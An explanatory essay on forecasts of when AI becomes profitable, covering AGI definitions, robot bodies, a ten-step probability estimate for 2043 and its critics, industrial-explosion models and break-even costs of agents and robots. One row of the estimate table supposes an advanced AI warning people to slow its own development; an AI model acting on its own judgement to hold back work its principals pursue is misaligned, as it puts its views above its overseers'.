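# Is profitable AI decades away? The obstacles between capable systems, robot bodies and commercial deployment

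## The claim, its three obstacles and what counts as an economic case

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work for which people use their intelligence, from translating a contract to steering a car. People disagree about when it will be worth paying for. According to one argument, that is decades away because three steps must happen in order. Someone has to build a system that can do the work, then a robot body good enough for that system to act through, and then put the two to work at a profit. Each step would take years, so together they would take decades, even if no single step looks hopeless.

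A related argument is that employers will first use AI as cheap labour, so it has to cost less than the wage of the person who does the job now. Few employers will pay $40 an hour for a robot cleaner where human cleaners earn $15.

Both arguments are about a mechanical worker, which fits badly with what companies sell today. By December 2026, AI companies were taking in tens of billions of dollars a quarter from software, while general-purpose robots were mostly still in trials. A claim that AI does or doesn't pay therefore means little without specifying which AI and who is supposed to gain.

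### The system, the body and the customer

Human-level AI, which many writers call artificial general intelligence or AGI, is a system that can do nearly all the work people do, but writers differ over whether that includes physical work. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), an economics paper on wages and output, defines AGI as AI that performs all cognitive tasks at human level. AGI in this sense could arrive without any new robots. *Taking AGI literally bananas* (2026) defines it more widely, as AI that can do every task any human can do, including physical tasks through a robot. AGI would then require working robots, so the first two obstacles become one.

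Some definitions also include a price. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, multiplied ten estimated probabilities to get a 0.4% chance that AI could do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less by 2043. They set the ceiling at $25 an hour, including the cost of running the software, any robot body the job needs, and a share of training. Their definition excludes self-driving vehicles that automate every driving job, and robots that can do most human labour but cost too much to replace low-wage workers. A great deal of AI could be profitable without meeting this definition, so a long wait for AGI in their sense is no reason to expect a long wait for profitable AI.

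Embodied AI is AI that acts in the physical world through a robot or a vehicle, such as a driverless taxi. Most people, though, picture a humanoid robot, a general-purpose machine of roughly human shape, usually with two arms and hands. In *AI in robotics*, the International Federation of Robotics describes the industry's vision as giving AI "its own robot body".

AI needs a body for some work because software can't lift a patient or unload a truck. In *The key detail everyone’s getting wrong about AI and the economy*, the neuroscientist Körding and the labour economist Marinescu point out that a baseball batter with an infinitely clever brain would still miss some balls, because some are out of reach and others come too fast. More intelligence helps with a task, but it helps less and less while the physical side stays the same. They call this intelligence saturation. They think AI may be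 taking over purely mental work very fast, and that bodies, buildings and equipment then hold back the rest.

AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* takes the opposite view, arguing that AI able to do cognitive work could also do physical work, because the machinery it needs is relatively straightforward to build, and that its labour would be cheap. The disagreement is over whether a clever enough system would shorten the wait for robot bodies. Körding and Marinescu's working paper, *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025), doesn't settle this, because its economic model assumes slower progress for robots based on their past record. The model can show what follows if bodies lag behind software, but not that they will keep lagging.

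Even if both the system and the body exist, someone still has to find customers, keep the machines running and charge more than that costs. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation between Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, includes an example. Lee once visited a university campus where a company called Starship used wheeled robots to deliver lunch at four miles an hour. The robots worked, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Six years later the company was far bigger, but its robots were not everywhere. Lee suspects that some mixture of reliability, repairs, maintenance workers' wages and thin margins held it back, but he can't say exactly why growth wasn't faster. The case is decent evidence that a working machine can spread slowly, though it is weak evidence of why.

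Lee's worries about humanoids are more specific. A robot that goes back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow has worn out will not be profitable. He says that for most tasks, a simpler and sturdier machine can already do 90% of the job if a person carries the parts over to it, so a humanoid has to compete with that machine and its human helper as well as with an unaided worker. Building factories and getting regulatory approval also take time. Lee allows 10 to 20 years between a humanoid prototype with all the abilities of a person and a fleet of 100 million or a billion robots that are cheap to run and easy to repair.

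AI without a body faces its own version of this obstacle in diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms and households after it works. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, divide the path from invention to effect into four stages. Developers improve the models, companies turn them into products, users learn what to do with the products, and organisations and laws adapt. The last stage can stall for decades. They note that air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not replacing it. But the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that people had taken up AI faster than they took up the personal computer, and that over half the population used it in some countries but probably under 10% did across much of Africa, Asia and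 Latin America.

The total delay depends on how much the three waits overlap as well as on how long each one lasts. Three ten-year waits take thirty years end to end, but sixteen if work on each step begins three years after work on the previous one. Ajeya Cotra, Lee's partner in the conversation, expects this kind of overlap. She says companies are trying to automate physical and mental work at the same time, and factories already turn out humanoids by the thousand or the ten thousand. She leans towards thinking that these machines lack good brains more than good bodies. If so, better software would make existing robots useful, and part of the second wait would be over before the first had ended. Lee grants that cheap and reliable robots with poor hands could still do a lot, perhaps after someone redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs. How capable a robot needs to be therefore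 depends on its price and on what people are willing to rearrange around it.

### Work through a computer and work with hands

Robot bodies matter only for physical work, which needs a person or machine on site. Computer work is anything a person could do entirely through a screen, from anywhere. Körding and Marinescu count surgery, live courtroom advocacy and classroom teaching as physical work, although all three take a good deal of thought.

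One estimate of how much work falls on each side comes from Dingel and Neiman (2020). In *How many jobs can be done at home?*, they reviewed every occupation in the United States and judged that people could do 37% of jobs entirely from home. Those jobs accounted for 46% of all wages. The share of jobs was lower in poorer countries. Dingel and Neiman call their figure an upper bound in ProMarket's *How many jobs can be done at home in the United States*. For example, they counted 98% of the country's 8.8 million teachers as able to work from home, since schools were teaching remotely at the time. Körding and Marinescu put classroom teachers on the physical side, partly because pupils learned less remotely. Which side millions of jobs fall on therefore depends on how good the remote version has to be.

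Using these numbers for AI has another problem. As Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* points out, Dingel and Neiman wanted to know what people could do at home in a pandemic, when everyone accepted lower standards, whereas a forecaster of AI wants to know which tasks a program could do if it controlled a computer. The figures still give a rough size for the robot-body obstacle in the United States, since at least 63% of jobs, accounting for more than half of all wages, require a person to be present for some of the work. Many of these jobs also include desk work, which software could take over while a person still does the rest on site.

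Strength is a small part of the difficulty. The Bureau of Labor Statistics classed 30.3% of American workers in 2025 as having sedentary jobs, 33.7% as having light ones and 6.2% as having heavy ones. But more than 99.5% of workers need gross manipulation, the ordinary use of the hands to hold and move things, according to the bureau's *May the (Labor) Force be with You* (2026). That share must include nearly every office worker, so it describes how people do their jobs now. A machine wouldn't necessarily need hands to get the same result, since a program can file a document electronically without them.

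### Four meanings of an economic case

There is an economic case for AI if it is worth paying for, which can mean at least four things. Suppose a company rents out a robot that folds hotel sheets. A hotel pays $20 an hour, all costs included, for a person to do the folding. The robot works at the same speed and rents for $12 an hour, but each hour it also takes $3 worth of a housekeeper's time to load it and clear jams.

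1. The buyer saves money. The hotel pays $15 an hour where it used to pay $20.
2. The seller covers its running costs. Each hour of folding costs the company $3 in electricity and computing, $4 in repairs and wear, and $3 for a person in an office who takes over by remote control when the robot gets stuck (engineers call this teleoperation). That makes $10 against $12 of rent. Revenue and cost for one robot or one task, before the company's fixed costs, are its unit economics, and here they are positive.
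3. The investors recover all they put in. They spent $500 million on designing the robot, training its software and building a factory. With 1,000 robots, each folding for 5,000 hours a year, the $2 margin brings in $10 million a year, and the investors wait fifty years for their money. With 25,000 robots they wait two.
4. National output or employment visibly changes. Even 25,000 robots do the work of only about 62,500 full-time folders. In a country with 150 million workers that is one job in 2,400, and no statistician would notice.

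With 1,000 robots, the hotel gains and the seller covers its running costs, but the investors face heavy losses. With 25,000, the investors do well, but the national figures still don't change. Other combinations are possible. If a rival pushes the rent down to $9, the hotel saves $8 an hour and the seller loses $1. If the same robot is offered at its original rent in a country where folding costs a hotel $10 an hour, the hotel no longer has an economic case for renting it.

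The national case can hold even when the investors' case fails. If fifty companies build robot factories in the same year, the construction counts towards that year's output whether or not any hotel ever rents a robot. AI's economic effects today are harder to interpret for a similar reason. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reported in June 2026 that the AI boom had doubled computing infrastructure's share of American output. That figure reflects spending on building AI, and it would be the same in the year of construction even if the data centres later stood half empty.

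For software, the seller's main running cost is usually inference cost, the cost of running a trained model on a task. Training the model is a separate, earlier expense. The two are of similar size at a large AI company. According to press reports that Epoch AI collected, Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on training in 2025 and about $2.7 billion on inference. Inference cost also depends on how much computing power the model uses for each answer. Developers now let models use more of it on intermediate steps before they answer, which improves results on difficult problems, as Bengio and colleagues describe, but also makes each answer more expensive. Whether a system can do a job may therefore depend on how much is spent on running it.

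The seller's case and the investors' case differ in practice. In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) estimated that OpenAI's sales in the months when GPT-5 was its main model more than covered the cost of computing but did not cover the cost of earlier research.

### What each kind of evidence can reach

Most kinds of evidence on the argument bear on one obstacle or one meaning of the economic case. Estimates that multiply or add up the steps can show which assumption contributes most to a late date, though their inputs are largely judgement. Calculations that compare a machine's cost with a wage bear on the buyer's case. Tests of AI on paid computer work measure capability on tasks that need no robot body, but Narayanan warns in *AI as Normal Technology* that evaluating a model doesn't show whether a product built on it is useful.

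For embodied AI, the nearest equivalent is the robot trial, which can show how well the robot's hands work, how often it breaks and what an hour of its labour costs. Trials are short, so the length of the deployment stage has to be estimated from the histories of older machines that worked for years before they became profitable. Company accounts provide evidence on the seller's and the investors' cases, but only for products already on sale. For the dates themselves, old forecasts that have come due show how far, and in which direction, earlier forecasters missed. Panels of experts and practised forecasters give the current range of opinion, but their answers have to be read alongside the exact wording of the question, because a panel asked about AGI without robots is forecasting a different event from one asked about AGI with them.

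## Estimates that chain the obstacles together

Suppose a capable AI system takes 15 years to develop, a good enough robot body takes 10, and deploying the two at a profit takes another 10. The three stages take 35 years if done one after another, but 15 if they all start today, because the longest takes 15. The total can be shorter still if the AI system speeds up the work before it is finished. For example, after five years the unfinished system might double the pace of all remaining work, including work on itself. The ten years left on the system would then take five, the five years left on each of the other stages would take two and a half, and everything would be ready ten years from today.

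Two people can therefore agree about how hard each stage is and still give dates 25 years apart, if one assumes the stages happen at the same time and the other assumes they happen one after another. Neither assumption is realistic, because some of the work can overlap, but nobody can find out how often a robot breaks down in hotels before the robot exists.

A forecaster can pick a date and estimate the probability that every stage will be finished by then, instead of guessing how long each stage will take. The most detailed pessimistic estimate takes this approach.

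### Ten steps to 2043

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote their estimate in 2023 for the AI Worldviews Contest, which the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy held to find challenges to its views. Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Sanders at OpenAI. They used the contest's definition of AGI, and their ten steps gave a 0.4% chance of reaching it by 2043. The contest's judges put the chance between 10% and 45%.

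Each of their numbers is a conditional probability, the chance of one event given that certain others have happened. For example, they thought it unlikely that anyone would build chip factories at a record pace in an ordinary future, but much likelier in a future where AI could already do most jobs, and they used the second figure. Multiplying such numbers is valid even when the steps influence one another, provided that each number is really conditional on success in the earlier steps and that every step is necessary.

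| What has to happen by 2043 | Chance | Reason | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | Progress is promising, but nobody knows how to do it, and driving and radiology have taken longer than expected | 60% |
| AI learns jobs faster than people do | 40% | People learn many skills through years of practice, and there may not be years to spare | 24% |
| Running the AI costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | The cost has to fall about 100,000-fold from that of matching a brain in 2023 | 3.8% |
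| Companies make cheap, capable robots in quantity | 60% | Robots still fail at basic tasks, but they are improving and AI would help | 2.3% |
| Chip and power production grows enough | 46% | This is easy if AI needs little hardware and nearly impossible if it needs a lot | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not push it past 2043 | 70% | Threatened jobs and security fears would press governments to act | 0.74% |
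| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | An advanced but expensive AI might warn people to slow down | 0.67% |
| War does not push it past 2043 | 70% | A severe war has a 40% chance, and three in four such wars would delay AI too long | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not push it past 2043 | 90% | Natural and engineered pandemics each have a 5% chance of doing so | 0.42% |
| A depression does not push it past 2043 | 95% | A depression has a 10% chance, and half of them would delay AI too long | 0.40% |

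The learning step is the least familiar. A person takes 20 to 30 years to become a chemist or a lawyer, and spends much of that time trying things and seeing what happens. A faster computer doesn't shorten this kind of practice. An AI chef that learns from each soufflé before baking the next can't get through a hundred of them any faster than a human chef can. If the right algorithms arrived in 2038, developers would have five years to train AI for nearly every job in the economy by 2043. They would need a way round the slow practice, such as realistic simulations, huge collections of recordings of people at work, or many copies that practise at once and pool what they learn.

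For the chip step, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered seven equally likely levels of need, from under 100,000 silicon wafers (the discs that chips are cut from) to over a billion. They gave the industry a 98% chance of supplying both the wafers and the electricity at the lowest level and less than 1% at the highest, with an average of 46% across the seven levels. Most of the war risk comes from Taiwan, whose factories made nearly all advanced AI chips.

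### Where the 16% comes from

The cost step starts from the human brain, the only thing known to be capable of all human work. Ajeya Cotra, who expects the three obstacles to overlap, estimated in a 2020 draft report that the brain performs around 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second. The brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and each fires about once a second. She counted one operation per firing, then allowed a further factor of ten to be safe.

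Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought this was far too low. They multiplied it by 1,000 because Beniaguev and colleagues had needed a network of about 1,000 artificial neurons to reproduce the behaviour of a single real one. They multiplied it by another 100 because a real neuron can fire about 100 times a second and also processes its inputs when it doesn't fire. That brought their estimate for the brain to between 10²⁰ and 10²¹ operations a second.

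In 2023 Nvidia's H100, then a leading AI chip, performed about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. At an optimistic rent of $2.50 an hour per chip, matching a brain with H100s would cost between $250,000 and $2.5 million an hour.

Better chips could provide only part of the saving. Computing per dollar had been improving by about 27% a year, which over 15 years makes it roughly 38 times better, and they left the last five years before 2043 for manufacturing. They gave a 98% chance to at least a tenfold improvement, 48% to a hundredfold one, 8% to a thousandfold one and 2% to anything beyond that. The rest of the saving has to come from AI that needs much less computing than a brain. Here they admitted that they didn't know, and spread their bets evenly over ten possibilities, from 10¹⁶ operations a second or fewer up to 10²⁵ or more. These are the combinations that end up cheap enough:

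| Operations a second the AI needs | Chip improvement required | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ or fewer | 10-fold | 10% × 98% = 9.8% |
| about 10¹⁷ | 100-fold | 10% × 48% = 4.8% |
| about 10¹⁸ | 1,000-fold | 10% × 8% = 0.8% |
| about 10¹⁹ | 10,000-fold | 10% × 2% = 0.2% |

The included combinations add up to 15.6%, which rounds to 16%. Nearly two thirds of that comes from the top row, where AI needs at most a ten-thousandth of the computation the paper estimates a brain uses. The grid is also coarse, and combinations worth another ten percentage points put the cost of computing at almost exactly $25 an hour. Leaving them out is fair, because the $25 also has to cover training and any robot body, but a slightly higher ceiling would have raised the total to about 26%.

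The brain estimate matters more. Replacing it with Cotra's original figure, and leaving the rest of the grid unchanged, puts the cost step at about 66%. The final answer then rises from 0.4% to 1.6%, which is still very low.

### Changing the numbers

Even if the first three steps are certain, so that AI can do any job, learns quickly and runs for less than $25 an hour, the probabilities of the remaining seven multiply to about 10%, which is the bottom of the judges' range.

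No single step explains the result. Setting the cost step to 100% raises the overall probability to 2.5%, while doing the same for the robot step raises it only to 0.7%. This counts against the view that robot bodies are the main reason AI is decades away, since in this estimate they matter much less than the price of computing.

The result depends heavily on the number of steps. Ten steps with an 80% chance each give 11%, and ten with a 90% chance each give 35%, so someone who is fairly optimistic about every step will still conclude that the event is unlikely. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders raised this problem themselves and offered a test. They redid the estimate for 2100 instead of 2043, dropped the learning step because there would be time for slow training, and got 41%. This shows that the method can produce large probabilities and that their pessimism is mostly about the deadline, but it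 doesn't show that they chose the right steps.

### Should anyone multiply these steps?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued at length with Sanders against this estimate. His main objection was that the steps trade off against one another. Enough computing power can make up for poor algorithms. A very capable AI could do physical work with the robots of 2023, while a weak one would need a body better than a human's. If so, whether robots will be "good enough" depends on how good the AI is.

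He compared the method to a mistake about averages. If five random quantities are each equally likely to land above or below their averages, the chance that their sum beats its own average is about one half. Requiring all five to land above average gives one in 32. Sanders replied that their numbers were conditional and that the chip step already averaged over a wide range of needs. Christiano answered that conditioning doesn't help, and he was right. If strength in one step can make up for weakness in another, the steps are not all necessary, and multiplying their probabilities leaves out some of the ways to succeed.

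The cost step shows how much this can matter, because there the two authors did allow for trade-offs. Requiring both a hundredfold improvement in chips (48%) and an AI that needs no more than 10¹⁷ operations a second (20%) would have given a probability below 10%. Their grid also includes futures in which very efficient software makes up for disappointing chips, which raises the estimate to 16%.

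They didn't carry this over to the chip step. Most of the 16% comes from futures in which AI needs 10¹⁶ operations a second or fewer. At that level, they estimated that running enough AI to do a tenth of the world's work would take about 300,000 wafers, which they thought the industry could very likely produce. The billion-wafer scenarios remain only because training might still take an enormous amount of computation. The 46% is therefore probably too low if the cost step has succeeded.

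The first step has a similar problem. When Christiano asked what the 60% referred to, Sanders said it was the chance of algorithms that could learn nearly any human task with realistic amounts of time and computing. But the second step covers time and the third covers computing, so some of the same doubt seems to lower the estimate more than once.

Christiano also disputed the brain estimate. A self-driving car in 2023 ran on about 10¹⁴ operations a second. If driving takes even 1% of a person's brain, and the brain does 10²⁰ or more operations a second, the car had at most a ten-thousandth of the computing it should have needed, yet it more or less worked. Sanders called this an excellent argument but was reluctant to change his number, because the cars still struggled with crowded car parks, snow and unmapped roads. Those failures are a reasonable ground for doubting how good the cars were,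 but they don't explain why the cars could drive at all.

Christiano's objection about setbacks is only half right. He said that a war or a depression would delay AI, not make it impossible, so the estimate should add up delays instead of multiplying probabilities. Sanders replied that the 70% for war was already the chance that no war delays AI past 2043, not the chance of peace. That answers the objection as Christiano put it, but the 70% still depends on when the other steps are expected to be finished. Sanders and Allyn-Feuer expected AI to arrive near the deadline if it arrived in time at all, so a delay of a few years would be enough to miss it. Someone who expects the hard steps to be over by 2033 has ten years to spare and should worry much less about wars. For that person, the 10% left after treating the first three steps as certain is too low. It assumes a 38% chance of getting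 past all five setbacks in time, and raising that to 70% would raise the 10% to 19%.

The list also leaves out events that could speed up AI development. Governments might race each other to build AI, a boom might bring in more money, or an early and expensive system might make a key discovery. Another critic gave each of these a 5% chance of putting a late project back on schedule, for a combined chance of about 14%. Even at 1% each, the combined chance would be about 3%. Sanders agreed that it was reasonable to count them and that doing so led to much higher estimates. This objection is stronger than any of Christiano's, because a forecast as low as 0.4% is unreliable if it omits several events that each have a 1% chance.

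The largest disagreement was over whether AI would speed up its own development. Christiano expected AI to automate research well before it could do everything else, and expected that research to improve the algorithms, chips and robots further down the list. Sanders agreed that this was probably their main difference, but he thought a shortage of researchers was not what limited progress, because AI companies could hire from millions of clever people around the world and don't. If AI took over half the work at a company with 400 staff, the company would have the equivalent of 800. He thought that would be useful but wouldn't transform the field, because the tasks AI still did badly would then limit progress. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also noted that steam engines helped to mine the coal that powered them, and computers helped to design better computers, without either leading to runaway progress.

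80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* reduces the dispute to a measurable question: does the quality of algorithms at least double when the research effort on them doubles and the number of chips stays the same? If so, each round of progress leads to a bigger one until something else runs short. Estimates from past research are consistent with either answer, with a good chance that it is yes. Sanders's case against a feedback loop is therefore weaker than his historical examples suggest, though a software loop would still run into the limits of chip and robot production.

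### What has happened since 2023

The entry won no prize. Open Philanthropy rewarded six of 135 submissions, according to Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. That result is weak evidence about whether the estimate was right. The judges had nothing against late dates, since one of the two first prizes went to a paper arguing that financial markets don't expect such AI within 30 years. Schukraft also wrote that a different panel could reasonably have picked other winners. In a separate comment, he explained that the contest was looking for the best challenges to what the judges already believed, and said the winning entries hadn't moved their views very far.

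Recent events matter most for the first three steps. Damon Binder wrote in AI Frontiers that by August 2026 AI was producing original proofs on long-standing open problems in mathematics, and researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code. He also wrote that current systems were not close to AGI and that he had tried and failed to automate his own job. Still, 60% looks low for a step that has seen this much progress with 17 years left.

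Developers have made progress on learning by one of the routes that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders listed as possible but unproven. They train robots on recordings of people operating machines by remote control, and the robots can now fold laundry and put together cardboard boxes without having practised for twenty years. These are simple jobs, though, and the estimate requires machines that can do nearly all jobs.

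AI is already far cheaper than people at transcription, routine translation and writing short programs, and the price of any fixed level of ability is falling quickly. This suggests that the brain is a poor guide to what a particular job will need, though a brain-sized estimate could still be right for AI that can do everything.

There is less evidence on the later steps. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubted that investors would fund chips and power plants before the returns were clear, but spending has since doubled computing infrastructure's share of American output. The evidence on regulation is mixed. The American government put export controls on one of Anthropic's models days after its release, which supports their view that governments would intervene, but it soon lifted the controls.

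Raising the probabilities of the first three steps to 90%, 70% and 50% in response to all this, and leaving the others unchanged, would give 3.3%, eight times the original figure. Getting well above 10% would require raising the probabilities of later steps too, or using a different method.

Sanders named some developments that would change his mind. He would not be surprised if driverless taxis were common across the United States by 2030 but rare elsewhere. If they still had trouble with crowded car parks and unusual situations, he would become more pessimistic. He would become much more optimistic if they spread rapidly to many countries and quickly learned unfamiliar road signs and rules, because that would mean AI could apply what it had learned in new places.

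### A chain that runs fast

Other writers also break the future into stages and come to nearly the opposite conclusion. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar (2025) of Forethought, a research institute in Oxford, argue in *The industrial explosion* that once AI can do all mental work, the physical economy could follow within years. They describe three stages:

1. AI directs human workers. Software works out what to build and how, and people carry out the instructions. Physical output could grow tenfold within a few years.
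2. Robots replace the human workers and build more robots and factories. With existing physical technology, the whole stock of machines could copy itself about once a year.
3. Very small machines assemble materials almost atom by atom. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a later conversation between Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill, covers the case for output that doubles every week at this point, and the natural resources that might prevent it.

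In this chain, people do the physical work until robots are good enough. An employer with excellent software and poor robots can use the software to give workers better instructions, then use the extra output to build better robots. Solving the software problem therefore starts to reduce the robot problem immediately, which is the kind of acceleration that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought unlikely.

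Binder's calculation in AI Frontiers independently supports the second stage. Since the 1930s, economists have compiled input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. Binder used these tables to work out the fastest rate at which an economy could grow if machines did all the labour and most of the output went into making more machines. Suppose that $100 million worth of robots and factories produces another $110 million worth a year, of which $10 million replaces what has worn out. The stock doubles in a year. Today's economy can't grow like this because a new factory needs new workers, so people consume about four fifths of what they produce.

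Using American tables for 2017 that cover 402 industries, Binder found a doubling time of about a year, and well under two years after allowing for construction delays. If half the output went to consumers, doubling would take 20 months. Giving up fossil fuels would bring it closer to two years. Making the robots and chips ten times as expensive hardly changed the result, because they are a small part of what an industrial economy has to build. According to Forethought's *How fast is post AGI growth*, an interview with Binder, the doubling time stays close to a year even under heavy regulation.

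The weakest part of Davidson and Hadshar's chain is the tenfold jump at the start. A tenfold rise is more than three doublings, and Binder, who is not a pessimist, expects the economy's overall production to take several years to double even once. Electricity alone would take about four years to double and two more to double again. Binder assumes no new technology, so better methods could close part of the gap. But even with perfect instructions, people can do only so much physical work, and they still need steel, power and machine tools. The intelligence saturation that Körding and Marinescu describe applies to this stage more than to any other.

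The second stage depends on robots that can do nearly everything a factory needs, including repairing other robots. Binder argues that a few leftover human tasks wouldn't matter much. If people still had to do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could do it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This works if ordinary workers can learn the leftover tasks, but less well if those tasks are scattered through every job, so that someone has to stand beside each machine.

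Both fast estimates also count from the moment AI can do all mental work, and neither gives a date for it. Binder writes that nobody knows whether it will come in 2030 or 2050, and that a few years of slow adoption hardly matter next to that uncertainty. The fast chain therefore contradicts Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's numbers for robots and chips, but not their doubts about algorithms, learning and cost. If those first three steps succeeded by the early 2030s and the fast chain is right, robots and chips would be close to certain by 2043, leaving only the setbacks. With Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's own figures for the setbacks, the overall probability by 2043 would be 38%.

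If the number of humanoid robots doubled every year, growing from 10,000 to 100 million would take a little over 13 years. That falls within the 10 to 20 years Timothy B. Lee allows between a fully capable prototype and a fleet of that size. Binder expects factories to be producing tens of millions of robots within a few years. This forecast depends on investors outbidding other industries for machinery, materials and construction workers, which they would do only if each robot earned more than it cost.

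## When a machine is cheaper than a worker, and whether cheap labour comes first

A worker costs an employer more than the wage, because the employer also pays for benefits such as health insurance. *AlphaEval* (2026), a test of AI agents on business tasks, multiplies American wages by 1.3 to allow for this. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses 1.45, because wages make up only 69% of what American employers spend on staff. At the higher figure, someone paid $18 an hour costs about $26, so a machine is cheaper only if it does the same amount of work for less than that.

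### The break-even rule

A machine's cost for an hour's worth of a person's work is:

> (purchase cost ÷ lifetime working hours + energy + repair + inference + human supervision) ÷ output relative to a worker

Purchase cost includes setting the machine up, and the other items in the brackets are costs per hour of running it. A machine that does half as much acceptable work per hour as a person has a relative output of 0.5, so its hourly cost counts double. Buying the machine makes economic sense if the result is below the hourly wage bill. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's ceiling of $25 an hour is one such limit, applied to the whole economy.

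Suppose an insurer uses an AI agent, a program that works through a task in many steps, to process claims. Connecting the agent to the company's systems costs $50,000. Over its life, the agent takes on 10,000 hours' worth of human work, about one full-time job for five years. Someone spends 15 minutes checking each hour's worth of work. The insurer can use 80% of the results, and its staff, who cost $60 an hour, do the rest.

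Suppose also that a warehouse buys a robot for $60,000 to unload boxes. It runs for 15,000 hours at 70% of a person's speed, and one supervisor, who costs $30 an hour, looks after five robots. A human unloader costs $26 an hour. These figures are assumptions chosen to show how the rule works.

| Input | Agent: assumption | Agent's cost if this input is twice as bad | Robot: assumption | Robot's cost if this input is twice as bad |
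|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase and set-up | $5.00 | $36.25 | $4.00 | $25.71 |
| Energy | included in inference | – | $0.50 | $20.71 |
| Repair or upkeep | $2.00 | $32.50 | $2.50 | $23.57 |
| Inference | $2.00 | $32.50 | $1.00 | $21.43 |
| Human supervision | $15.00 | $48.75 | $6.00 | $28.57 |
| Output relative to a worker | 80% | $60.00 | 70% | $40.00 |
| **Cost with no changes** | **$30.00** | | **$20.00** | |
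| **Wage bill to beat** | **$60.00** | | **$26.00** | |

Output matters most in both examples because every other cost is divided by it. If the insurer could use only 40% of the agent's results, the whole saving would disappear. Supervision is the second most important factor. The robot would still be slightly cheaper than the worker if its price doubled, but not if it needed twice as much supervision.

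The agent's hourly cost also depends on how much work there is. If the insurer had only 1,000 hours of claims to process, the set-up would come to $50 an hour instead of $5, and the agent would cost $86 for work that a person does for $60.

### Why free computing would not be enough

When a person has to check the machine's work, cheaper computing lowers only part of the cost. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) describes a company that uses AI for a task only when computing and checking together cost less than having a person do it. Suppose a task takes a person an hour and costs $60. If checking and correcting the AI's work takes 15 minutes, the computing can cost up to $45. If checking takes 50 minutes, the limit is $10, and if it takes the full hour, even free computing saves nothing.

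For short tasks, computing is already cheap. *Artificial Effort* (2026) tested language models on the kind of work people are paid to do on online research platforms. The two most accurate models got 82.5% right for less than $0.25 a task, and a cheaper one got 78% right for $0.03 a task.

*Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) tested engineering agents on one small computer. For each new type of task, someone had to write a checking program and set the criteria for success before the first usable comparison. This labour was the largest cost and electricity the smallest, although electricity would matter more on faster hardware. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) points out that a cheaper model run can raise the total cost if people then have to redo more of the work.

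In *Agent economics*, a rough model from February 2026, an agent's cost per success rises exponentially with the length of the task, while a person's cost rises only in proportion. For example, suppose an agent completes half of all one-hour tasks and its chances halve with every further hour. It then completes one in 256 eight-hour tasks. At $2 an hour for inference, each success costs about $4,100, compared with $480 for a person at $60 an hour. Halving the price of inference would lower the agent's cost to about $2,050. If the agent could instead complete half of all two-hour tasks, the cost would fall to $256. These figures exclude the cost of paying someone to identify the successful attempt.

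Real agents may not deteriorate so fast. *On economics of A(S)I agents* assumes that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task, and finds that checking costs far more than inference. Evidence on past costs is also disputed. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, the philosopher Toby Ord found moderate evidence that they were. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replied that the cost of running an agent, as a share of what a person would cost, had not risen from one leading model to the next. When spending on agents was capped at 1/32 of the human cost, the length of the tasks they could do still doubled about every three months. That is fairly strong evidence that the tasks aren't getting longer because of higher spending, but it leaves out how much checking the results need.

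Mistakes that nobody catches cost money as well. Infante, in *When will AI transform the economy?*, imagines a firm that pays translators $60 an hour. A book of 5,000 sentences takes 300 hours, or $18,000. Checking a machine translation takes 100 hours, or $6,000, plus the time to redo the bad sentences. The firm can also publish the machine's version unchecked, but each wrong sentence then loses it $50 of future business. Infante treats the machine itself as practically free. If redoing a sentence costs as much as translating it did, the choices look like this:

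| Sentences the machine gets right | Person alone | Machine plus checking | Machine alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $18,000 | $20,400 | $200,000 |
| 50% | $18,000 | $15,000 | $125,000 |
| 95% | $18,000 | $6,900 | $12,500 |
| 99% | $18,000 | $6,180 | $2,500 |

The translators' hours shrink gradually until the machine is about 97% accurate, and then the firm doesn't need them at all. Infante admits that the $50 is arbitrary. With a higher figure, the firm would keep translators until the machine was closer to perfect accuracy.

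### Which tasks are worth automating

Svanberg and colleagues applied the break-even rule to computer vision, software that interprets images. They used prices from 2023 or earlier and assumed that each company would build its own system, so their results reflect conditions at that time.

The researchers searched a US government list of nearly 20,000 job tasks and found 420 that depend on looking at something, such as inspecting products for defects. In an online survey, people who knew each task said how accurate a worker has to be. The researchers used a cost model to estimate the price of the training images and computing needed to reach that accuracy. They added $1.765 million to build each system and about $243,000 a year to maintain it, then compared the five-year total with what firms of different sizes pay people to do the task.

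One example is a bakery with five bakers earning $48,000 each. Checking ingredients makes up about 6% of a baker's duties, so a camera that did this would save about $14,000 a year. On the study's figures, a bakery would need roughly 150 bakers for the savings to cover the engineering cost alone.

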